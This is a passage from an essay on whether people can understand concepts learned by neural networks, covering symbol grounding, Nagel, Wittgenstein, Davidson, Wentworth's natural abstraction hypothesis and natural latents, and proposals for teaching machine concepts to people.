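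The theory may also not hold for all human concepts. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) separates a weak view, that sensory representations partly make up some concepts, from a strong view, that they partly make up all of them. The weak view is widely accepted for concepts such as "red", but the strong view must also cover concepts such as "two", where it is much less plausible. Chalmers reads the current evidence as strongly favouring amodal representation in abstract domains such as mathematics.

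### A dictionary that leads only to more words

The best-known argument for the acquisition claim is the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up a string of shapes and find more shapes, without ever reaching the things they stand for. *Grounding* is whatever connects symbols to those things. Harnad objected that the symbols in symbolic AI had no grounding of their own. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, he wanted symbols to mean something to the system itself, unlike the words in a book, which mean nothing to the book.

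Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses, through representations that preserve an object's sensory shape and others that keep only the features that distinguish its category from others. Other symbols can then get their meaning through words. Somebody who has seen snow and houses, for example, can learn what an igloo is from a description. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024), written partly as a conversation with GPT-4, calls the tie to the senses direct grounding and learning through words indirect grounding.

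This is a problem for language models but rather encouraging for the people who study them. Human interpreters know many grounded words and can use them to learn new concepts indirectly. They also don't have to rely on definitions alone, because they can look at the texts or photographs on which a feature is active. Harnad's problem therefore supports the acquisition claim at most.

In a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never encountered a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often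 answer questions of this sort plausibly. But they think a problem remains, since the octopus could give a good answer in words that mean nothing to it.

They restate Harnad's problem for networks, which compute with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols, and distinguish five kinds of grounding:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, such as a dog.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to sensory and motor representations in the same system, such as a mental image of a dog.
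- *Relational* grounding connects a word to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative* grounding is the work that speakers do to settle on a shared meaning.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects a word to a store of facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem of words being defined only by other words. Harnad's solution connects the word "dog" to an image, but something still has to make the image about dogs. They imagine a brain implant that records everything its wearer senses and does, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network's words would be closely tied to sights, sounds and movements. But the network would have no more direct contact with the world than a language model has, because both learn from records of other people's interactions with the world.

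Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a representation refers to a thing when a chain of causes carries information from the thing to the representation, and a history of learning has given the representation the function of carrying that information. Without that function, the representation could not be wrong about the thing. The chain can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because they learned the word from other people, and text extends the chain to language models. In these models, the function can come from training in which people reward truthful answers and penalise false ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

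Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from referring to things if doing so is not evidence that it understands language. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how text could help. It argues that people leave patterns in language when they refer to things, and that training can turn these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model.

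If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, interpreters benefit because they can study whatever a representation refers to, though they may have to look outside the network to find out what that is. Chalmers borrows a thought experiment in which a distant planet has a liquid that is just like water but chemically different. Two physically identical systems, one on Earth and one on that planet, could use the word "water" for different substances. Their activations would match exactly, so nobody could tell from the activations alone which liquid either system was referring to.

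### What a mind without senses could think about

Chalmers also challenges the acquisition claim by asking whether thought needs senses at all. He imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, in which a man created floating in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, would still affirm that he existed.

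A pure thinker that does arithmetic seems conceivable. Chalmers argues that we should therefore accept it as possible unless something gives us reason not to, such as a discovery that all thinking depends on sensing. He considers possible objections, including theories that tie thought to the body or to action, and finds good support only for versions that cover some thoughts but not all. He calls his case far from conclusive, and readers who distrust arguments from what we can conceive will find it weaker.

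Chalmers also lists what a being without senses could think, which is more useful for interpretation. It could have the concepts of number, object, cause, law, truth and itself, and could suppose that certain quantities exist and obey certain laws. It could not fully have the concepts of red, loud or painful, and probably not those of walking or dancing. It would know space as a mathematical structure but not as something seen or moved through. If it could also read and write, it could pick up "Obama" and "water" from other people's use of the words, but its grasp of "red" would remain partial. Chalmers compares the being to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who learns about colour in a black-and-white room. He claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

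Taking away the being's senses removes some human concepts and adds none, so people have every concept it keeps. A missing body therefore cannot by itself explain a concept that only machines have. Such a concept would need another source, perhaps patterns too intricate for anyone to have noticed, and that intricacy would make it hard for people to interpret.

### Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) argues that a person can form a conception of a bat's conscious experience only by taking up the bat's point of view. This is narrower than the claim people often cite the essay to prove, that we cannot understand alien minds. Bats perceive mainly by sonar. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. Nagel allows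 that people can take up the bat's point of view roughly or in part. Some blind people detect objects by the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and knowing what that is like might help.

Thomas Nagel argues that humans struggle to imagine a bat's experience but face no comparable obstacle to learning how its brain works. Similarly, he says, a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision could understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena but could never understand the human concept of a rainbow. This should worry anyone who hopes to interpret neural networks, because they want to understand the machine's concept as well as what it refers to.

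The Martian would lack only the knowledge of what a rainbow looks like. He could work out that people report one when the sun is behind them and raindrops ahead send its light back at an angle of about 42 degrees. He could then predict what people would say about a new scene, and how their reports would change if the sun moved. He could even find rainbows himself with an instrument that measures wavelength, as a colour-blind person could. People would lack something similar about a network's concepts only if there is something it is like to be the network, which is far from obvious. Even then, they could learn every distinction the network makes.

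Nagel separates structure from experience in this way. He proposes an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences to beings who cannot have them, for example by explaining sight to a person blind from birth. He expects the explanation to reach a limit eventually, but thinks that describing the structural features of perception would convey more than loose comparisons, such as the one between red and the sound of a trumpet. He accepts that some facts may be permanently beyond human concepts, a view he later defended against Davidson, but the facts he discusses here are about what experience is like.

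Physics suggests that people can understand much about a concept from its structure. Human eyes register almost no ultraviolet light, yet people can measure its wavelength, photograph the patterns it reveals on flowers and calculate how much of it a sunscreen blocks. We don't feel magnetic fields either. A field of strength B exerts a force of qvB on a charge q that crosses it at right angles at speed v, so doubling the speed doubles the force. Engineers use this formula to steer particles around accelerators. They can apply the concept to new cases and predict the effects of interventions, which is most of what people want from an interpreted feature.

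A follower of Lakoff and Johnson could reply that people still think about magnetism in bodily terms, such as pushes and field lines. That may well be true, but it greatly weakens the claim about interpretation. If these terms are enough to connect magnetic fields to bodily experience, the same terms could connect many machine concepts to it.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it" seems to summarize the interpretation claim. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, calls its reception "incredibly muddled". One common reading relies on Wittgenstein's idea of a *form of life*, roughly the shared activities and reactions that give words their use. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock suggests that lions live and behave so differently from us that we could never learn their language. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker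 go further, arguing that a lion's life is too far from ours for its noises to count as speech at all. On both views, the body matters because it shapes how the lion lives. It is hard to say what this implies for a language model, which learned its words from people but doesn't live as they do.

Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, rejects both readings. Wittgenstein held that we wouldn't call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them, so he probably did not have an unlearnable language in mind. The surrounding remarks are about people and the temptation to think that we would understand them if we could see what was going on inside them. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill his predecessor's cubs. Schroeder points out that we would find the lion no less strange if he announced this beforehand.

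Schroeder illustrates this kind of understanding with a Monty Python sketch in which a shop assistant puts a bag over his head whenever someone says "mattress". The customers can predict that he will do this, but they cannot *follow* him, in the sense of imagining that they might do the same.

On this reading, a complete translation of a network's activations into English might still leave us baffled by the network, because we would not share aims and reactions with it. We would not be missing a concept, just as everyone in the shop example knows what a mattress is. Someone who mainly wants to predict what a network will do next can manage without shared aims and reactions.

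### What the claims predict

The acquisition claim predicts that models trained only on text will know less than people about how things look, sound, smell and feel. Training on images, or on data from a robot's body, should narrow the gap. The theories differ on which concepts should be affected. If Lakoff and Johnson are right that people build abstract concepts on bodily ones, a model without a body should have difficulty with abstract concepts too. On Chalmers's view, the gaps should be mostly in sensory and bodily concepts, with little effect on mathematics or causation. People blind from birth offer a useful comparison because they too learn about colour from what others say. If they know a great deal about it, much of that knowledge must be learnable from language. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account makes no firm prediction about the size of any gap, since a model could refer to red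 and still know little about it.

If the interpretation claim is right, people will find a machine's concept harder to learn the further it lies from anything they can sense, and instruments, mathematics and practice will not remove the extra difficulty. Researchers could test this by training a network on data that people cannot perceive, finding a distinction it uses, and trying to teach it to them. They would also need to teach equally complicated distinctions about familiar things, such as red triangles, because people struggle with long rules about those too. If both kinds were about equally hard to learn, the difficulty would come from complexity and not from the lack of a bodily connection.

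Researchers could also turn the data into pictures or sounds before the lesson. If people then learned the distinction, a defender of the interpretation claim might say that the picture had connected the distinction to bodily experience. But the claim would then no longer rule out any concept that someone can plot.

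## The argument that the world gives people and machines the same concepts

One view, which rivals theories of embodiment, is that concepts come mainly from the world rather than from the learner's body. On this view, some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that almost any good learner will find them. If this is right, people and machines should share many concepts, and people should be able to learn most of the others. The best-developed version is the *natural abstraction hypothesis* of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He uses *abstraction* to mean a short summary of a complicated system that drops most of the detail but keeps what helps to predict other things.

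Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Each time two molecules collide, uncertainty about their velocities grows. Soon, earlier measurements of individual molecules no longer help to predict anything. Only quantities that collisions don't change still help, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) argues that this is true for a human, a superintelligence or an alien, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer's mind.

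*Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), gives a more everyday example, a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is going, but not the position of each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon swamps any effect they have. An animal with quite different aims would also need to know the cat's position and direction.

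Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Human compatibility doesn't follow from the other two claims, because the world could be full of good summaries that people don't use. Chan, Lang and Jenner spell out a further claim that matters more for interpretability, which is that general learners, such as people, can learn any natural abstraction once they have a reason to. For example, someone who has never seen snow will learn the concept from a few snowfalls. If this claim is right, machine concepts would not be fundamentally alien to us. But Chan, Lang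 and Jenner make an exception for abstractions too complex for a human brain, and untranslatable concepts could fall under it.

They also point out that the hypothesis requires natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. Someone watching a gear could track its speed and its temperature, or could track mixtures such as 0.6 times the speed plus 0.4 times the temperature. If every such mixture were equally useful, each learner could settle on a slightly different one. Under the hypothesis, learners will track speed and temperature rather than mixtures of the two.

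### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of this argument in *Natural Latents*. A *latent variable* is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses "flu" to explain a fever and a cough. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that a learner observes. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

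*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that either part is enough by itself to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once X₁ is known, and ε is a small permitted error. Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the two parts share, and redundancy keeps out anything that only one of them contains.

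Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but we don't know this. We flip it 1,000 times and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. At first, X₁ helps us predict X₂, because 350 heads in one batch suggests about 350 in the other. Once somebody tells us the bias, X₁ no longer helps us predict X₂, so the bias satisfies mediation. Each batch, like any other 500 flips, also reveals the bias with a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02.

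Other summaries of the flips fail one condition or the other. The exact order of heads and tails in the first batch fails redundancy, because we can't work it out from the second batch. "Mostly heads" passes redundancy but fails mediation, because it fits both a coin with a bias of 0.55 and one with a bias of 0.95, and the first batch would still help us tell which we had.

Even the bias is only an approximate natural latent. Two batches rarely give exactly the same estimate, so we have to round. If we round to the nearest tenth, a batch from this coin gives 0.7 about 98 per cent of the time. But rounding slightly weakens mediation. If we know only the rounded bias, 365 heads in the first batch suggests that the true bias is a little above 0.7, and so suggests a few extra heads in the second. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate.

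The grouping also matters, because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias. If X₁ and X₂ were one flip each, they would be correlated but have no useful natural latent.

### Translating between two learners

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Her latent is a function of Bob's if the value of his determines the value of hers.

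The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can compute Λ_A from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and she gets the same answer both ways. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ_B, so her two answers are independent too. Two independent quantities can match every time only if neither varies. So once we know Λ_B, Λ_A can have only one value.

A weaker condition would not be enough. Suppose Bob has no theory and simply memorises X₁. This latent satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁, learning X₁ again can't tell us anything about X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's even in this case, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could equally have memorised X₂, so X₂ alone must also determine it, which is the redundancy condition. In the coin example, Bob might record the first 500 flips and never think about bias, and Alice could still nearly always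 get her rounded bias from his record. When both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Small errors don't ruin the result. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Somebody who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other came up mostly heads, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that somebody who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

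If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, the theorem describes when people can find their own concepts in the network. It doesn't help them interpret the rest of what the network represents, and Bob's record of 500 flips contains a great deal of information besides the bias.

To apply the argument to a machine-specific concept, we have to swap the roles of person and machine. A natural concept in the machine is then guaranteed to be a function of the latent variables people already use only if people predict the observations exactly as the machine does. Doctors could not do that with the photographs of men's and women's retinas. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where a machine detects a pattern that people have missed, and those are the cases where a machine-specific concept is most likely.

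### Gaps in the theory

Later work has answered some of the criticisms made by Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote before these theorems appeared. They objected that the earlier results mostly concerned infinite limits, such as the information that survives at an unlimited distance. Such a limit leaves out a gear's rotation, which matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy. *Natural Latents* gives error bounds that apply to finite cases like the coin.

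They also objected that the mathematics didn't show how shared information divides into separate concepts. A theory by Sam Eisenstat, which *Condensation* (2025) introduces and likens to Wentworth's work, makes progress on this. Suppose we have pages torn from several French novels. All the pages share a language, but only those from the same novel share a hero. Eisenstat's theory assigns a separate latent to each group of observations that have something in common. If two learners do this perfectly, their latents match group by group, although recovering one learner's latent for a small group may also require the other's latents for the larger groups that contain it.

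A harder problem is that information can be present but unusable. Cryptographers can easily scramble a message in ways that are, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message still determines the original, so in the theorem's sense the original is a function of it. Bob's latent could likewise determine Alice's without anyone being able to translate it into hers. Wentworth largely accepts this. He writes that natural latents reveal a lot about which information has to be passed around and much less about how to represent it. He now works mainly on open problems of this kind, including how a trained network comes to store the structure of the world.

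The definitions also depend on how we describe the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero, say both near +3 or both near −3. Either position is enough to tell which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could just as well record the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them. Then only the midpoint shows the side, so the side is no longer redundant, although nothing physical has changed. Wentworth answers that physical influences are local, so separate regions of space are the obvious variables to start from. That seems reasonable for gases and gears, but it is less clear what the separate regions are for a model that reads text. The theorems avoid the problem by assuming that both learners divide their observations in the same way.

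The largest gap in the argument is that no one has proved that learners find natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell instead offer an intuition for why they would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited memory benefits from keeping it and discarding the rest. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Both benefits are plausible, but only experiments can show how strongly they affect what real networks learn.

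### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that data alone don't settle which categories a learner should use. A thing is *grue* if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for an emerald first examined in 2101.

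The date in the definition of "grue" is a poor reason to reject the concept, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which concepts the learner starts with. A learner that started with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention the date to define "green".

People expect the next emerald to be green because they already favour some categories over others. A network's design and training also bias it towards some categories. So a person's and a network's predictions could match on every example so far and differ on the next one. Natural latents don't remove this difficulty, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners make the same predictions, including about things neither has seen.

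Even two learners who agree about all future emeralds could store that belief differently, one as "green" and the other as "grue until 2100, then bleen". These carry the same information, so they count as equivalent in the theorems. A person who found the second version in a network might take a long time to recognise it, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's "mine" and "theirs".

### Different senses and different goals

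*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, argues that when learners share concepts, they do so almost entirely because they are alike. In the essay's example, two otherwise identical systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, and only the first is likely to form the concept "blue".

Different goals, like different sensors, could lead learners to form different concepts. In another of the essay's thought experiments, two players see the same six-by-six board of pixels and can flip any pixel between black and white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores for a white outer rim and a black centre. Both have too little memory to treat every pixel separately, so the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second "outer rim". The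 essay concludes that learners converge on the same concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, and that a hypothesis with so many conditions is close to trivial.

If the essay is right, bodies matter, because a body largely determines what an animal can observe and what it needs to predict.

Replying in the comments, Wentworth agrees that learners need mostly the same environment, but he doesn't think they need the same senses. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. He also doesn't think learners need the same goals, as long as those goals require fairly general abilities and the learners acquire them. He says a failure to converge under different goals would be one of the clearest refutations of his view. Narrower learners may use only some of the natural abstractions.

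This is a good answer to the example of the cameras, and the pixel game is surely too simple to require general abilities. But the hypothesis can be refuted only if someone decides in advance which learners are general enough. Otherwise its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying the learner was too narrow. The reply also limits what we can expect from specialised networks. A network that processes only retinal images is extremely narrow, so even on Wentworth's view its concepts may overlap very little with the ones doctors use.

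The essay's honeybee example is more encouraging for interpretability than the essay suggests. Bees use dances to tell one another about flowers some distance away. People didn't arrive at this concept by themselves and needed years of study to understand it. The essay counts this against convergence, since people learned the concept only because they set out to. But interpretability researchers also set out to learn the concepts of the systems they study, and bee researchers succeeded with an animal whose senses and way of life are very unlike ours.

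### Trees and justice

The hypothesis could hold for physical things and fail for much of what people care about. One commenter on Wentworth's plan to test it, *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), found it more plausible for trees than for justice. Human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. A mind without that history might have no reason to classify the same things as just.

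Another commenter gave an example from property law. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the space above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, the law changed so that landowners could not forbid flights overhead. People changed the concept of land ownership because they wanted to fly, not because they had discovered anything new about land.

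Wentworth accepts that needs affect which abstractions people use, so people on a tropical island may never need "snow". But he claims that two people who do have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different concepts, because no other natural abstraction is that close. He thinks this is why people can learn a word from a few examples. The argument is convincing for snow but much less so for ownership, because courts often have to decide cases near the boundary of that concept.

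Yudkowsky also thinks the answer depends on the kind of concept, a more moderate position than his remark in *AGI Ruin* about "incredibly alien" contents. In a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he writes that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts that concern possible actions, and the least in concepts that involve the AI's own workings. He suggests that an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right about their disagreement.

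A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update similarly suggests that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. But language models learn to predict what people write, which is hard without some grasp of love and humour. Wentworth agrees that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it, since others then need it to predict what those agents will do. So a language model, unlike an alien astronomer, has a reason to learn human social concepts. This reason does not extend to human-like concepts of the model's own workings, because few people have written about what it is like to have a model's internal limits, such as a shortage of attention heads.

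### Concepts that machines share and people lack

If different machines learned the same concepts, that would support Wentworth's convergence claim, but it would not show that people understand those concepts. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and it could be true even if parts of that model were unfamiliar to everyone. Two networks trained on the same retinal photographs might well come to rely on the same feature to tell men's eyes from women's. The match would be some evidence that the feature is really in the photographs, though it might also come from the networks' similar design. A doctor would not learn from the match what to look for.

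Some natural abstractions may be too large for people to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence that genetically similar trees have in common, which helps to predict things in many places because there are many such trees. He points out that people can still recognise that such an abstraction exists, name it and work out how to estimate it. With a computer to store the sequence, they could also check whether a new sample fits. They would be in the same position as the colour-blind person with an instrument for measuring wavelength.

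## The argument that people can learn whatever a machine has learned

Even if machines have concepts that people lack, people might be able to acquire all of them. Some philosophers have argued for something close to this by denying that we can make sense of the idea of a way of thinking permanently closed to us. Interpretability researchers tend to hope that better explanations, teaching and tools will help people learn these concepts.

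### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that people from different cultures or periods might think in wholly different systems of concepts, or *conceptual schemes*. He begins with the premise that if we can translate two languages into each other, their speakers share a scheme. People with a wholly different scheme would therefore have to speak a language we could not translate at all, but then it is unclear what reason we would have to call it a language.

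Davidson believes that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. Simply asserting this would finish the argument quickly, but he wants to prove it, so he looks at what schemes are supposed to do. Some philosophers say that a scheme organises the world or our experience of it. He replies that organising requires separate things to organise, such as the shoes and shirts in a closet, and that a language that picked out such things would already be a lot like ours. Others say that a scheme fits the evidence. In his view, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

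The argument now depends on whether we can understand truth without translation. Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must state when each of its sentences is true, using a translation of that sentence. A theory for German, for example, must state that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If this is our best account of truth, we have no clear idea of a true sentence that nobody could translate into our language.

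Davidson treats partial failures of translation differently. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can only start by assuming that they are right about most things. His example is a friend who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", a similar kind of boat. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. Davidson argues that there is no general principle for deciding whether such differences lie in beliefs or in concepts, so we could never establish that someone's concepts were radically unlike ours. He does accept small gaps, where one language has a word that another can't match, because we can explain what is missing using everything else we can translate.

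Davidson's argument gives optimists less support than they might want. He thought that if we can't make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he did not conclude that all speakers share one scheme.

### Translation without understanding

Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose mental age stays at nine. They could never grasp much of our science, but what it describes exists anyway. There could also be beings as far above us as we are above these people, who might understand things we never could. The philosopher Timothy Williamson makes a similar argument about superintelligent Martians whose language is mostly beyond us. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) defends Davidson against this argument.

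Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks that Nagel only explains why Davidson's conclusion is hard to believe and never addresses the reason for it, which is the link between truth and translation. Edward's own example avoids this problem. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child can understand simpler positions but will never understand ones like this. The child already has every concept in the explanation, including king, move and checkmate.

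So even if Davidson is right that every truth can be put into our language, there could still be truths we can't understand. Similarly, a researcher might describe a neural network's computation correctly using only familiar words and still produce something nobody could follow.

### Speakers and networks

Davidson's method uses the sentences a speaker accepts as true. A feature inside a network doesn't accept sentences, so an interpreter can't begin by assuming that the feature is right about most things. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can also locate a feature and intervene on it before they can translate it.

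This weakens the argument against alien concepts but doesn't remove it. A representation has to be able to misrepresent something, and to test whether it can, researchers need some idea of what it is meant to represent, which means they have already started to translate it.

The problem of the ketch and the yawl also applies to neural networks. If a feature labelled "dog" is active for wolves, the network may be mistaking wolves for dogs, or its concept may cover both. Sometimes its later behaviour helps show which. If it goes on to write about the wolf's owner and its lead, it has probably made a mistake. In other cases both readings will fit everything the network does, so researchers can choose more or less as they like between "a familiar concept with some errors" and "an unfamiliar concept".

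Language models do produce sentences, so Davidson's argument might apply more directly to what they write. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund draws on Cappelen and Dever's *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) to discuss several ways that writing could still have alien content. A model might have a word for an odd category, such as Goodman's "grue" or a disease nobody has detected. It might build sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates. Or its outputs might express something like a constraint on probabilities, rather than something true or false.

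An argument based on truth does not cover content that is neither true nor false. Such content can still be easy to understand. A feature that makes French words more likely to come next is not obviously true or false, but anyone can see what it does. By contrast, Eklund notes that some categories like "grue" may be too strange for people to learn in practice, even though they are ordinary predicates. How unusual a concept's logical form is may therefore be a poor guide to whether people can learn it.

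### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand everything important in a machine. The strong form covers any intelligence that contains implicit explanations of the world and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, people can understand most of what is important, but not necessarily all of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

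The idea comes largely from the physicist David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and it relies on a comparison with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that the ability to explain things has a similar threshold, and that people have crossed it. If so, a machine might think faster and remember more than people do, but it could not have explanations that people couldn't understand.

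The comparison has an important limit, because a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone with enough paper could do a network's arithmetic by hand. If the network needed a billion multiplications to produce one token, at ten seconds each, this would take about three centuries, and the person would still not know why the token was right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this difference themselves. They observe that researchers already know every number in a network and every operation it performs, but that this hasn't enabled them to understand what it does.

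Optimists therefore need a separate argument that people can understand whatever can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they don't offer one, and they ask others to prove or refute the principle. They also don't define the complexity class, which makes the principle hard to test. Whenever people failed to learn a concept, a defender could say that the machine belongs to a higher class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper also gives some reason for hope by connecting understanding with compression. Someone who understands a pendulum can replace a long record of its positions with an equation and a starting point. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and a regularity permits a shorter description, so there should be something in the network to explain. However, a description that is short for a computer may be far too long for a person.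 Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand, and that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules of thumb.

The weak form also has a problem, because it is unclear how to measure "most". One measure the paper suggests is variance explained, the share of the variation that an explanation recovers. But an explanation could recover 99 per cent of it and still miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs. This would hardly matter to someone curious about how the network recognises dogs, but it might matter a great deal to someone checking whether the network is safe.

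Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true. Their argument makes the question urgent, but it isn't evidence for either answer.

### New words for machine concepts

If people can learn machine concepts, they need a way to refer to them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim treat interpretability as a communication problem and propose that people and machines develop a shared vocabulary. Some new words would stand for human concepts that people want to teach machines, and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. People can combine a word with other words, ask questions with it and argue about whether it applies, all of which are harder to do with a feature's number in a dictionary.

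Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a useful new word needs the right level of abstraction. People will rarely be able to reuse a word that is too detailed, and one that is too general won't convey anything precise. For example, a name for AlphaGo's famous 37th move in that one position would be too detailed, and "strong move" would be too general. The useful word, if there is one, would also cover the other positions where the same idea applies. "Mine" is about right for Othello-GPT, since it applies to every square on every turn.

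Their demonstrations used one new word to control the length of a model's answers and another to make its answers more varied. People already have both concepts, so the demonstrations show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. Conveying a model's concept to people is harder, and experiments in which models define new words come closer to testing it.

A philosophical argument also suggests that coining the word is the easy part. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) asks whether angels or extraterrestrials could have a language that represents things no human language can. If the angels have a word "flurg", we can stipulate that our word F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. We do much the same when we call whoever robbed the grocery store "Pete the Robber". Researchers could likewise coin a word for whatever a certain feature tracks.

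Richardson distinguishes two kinds of understanding that such a word might bring. With *indirect* understanding, a person knows that the word has a certain meaning. With *direct* understanding, hearing a sentence is enough for the person to think the thought it expresses. Stipulating a word gives us indirect understanding with almost no effort, but direct understanding of an alien language might require mental abilities that people don't have.

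### Learning through conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models teach people directly. The model would talk with the learner at length, keep track of what they know or have misunderstood, and offer help without waiting for them to ask the right question. This follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. In one imagined lesson, a chess model infers that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play. It then designs puzzles that lead step by step to a new concept it calls "super_chess_37".

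They define a concept as a function f that gives a value c for an input x, or for an input together with the model's output y. To score a lesson, researchers use the test of predicting new cases and compare the learner's guess ĉ with

c = f(x, y)

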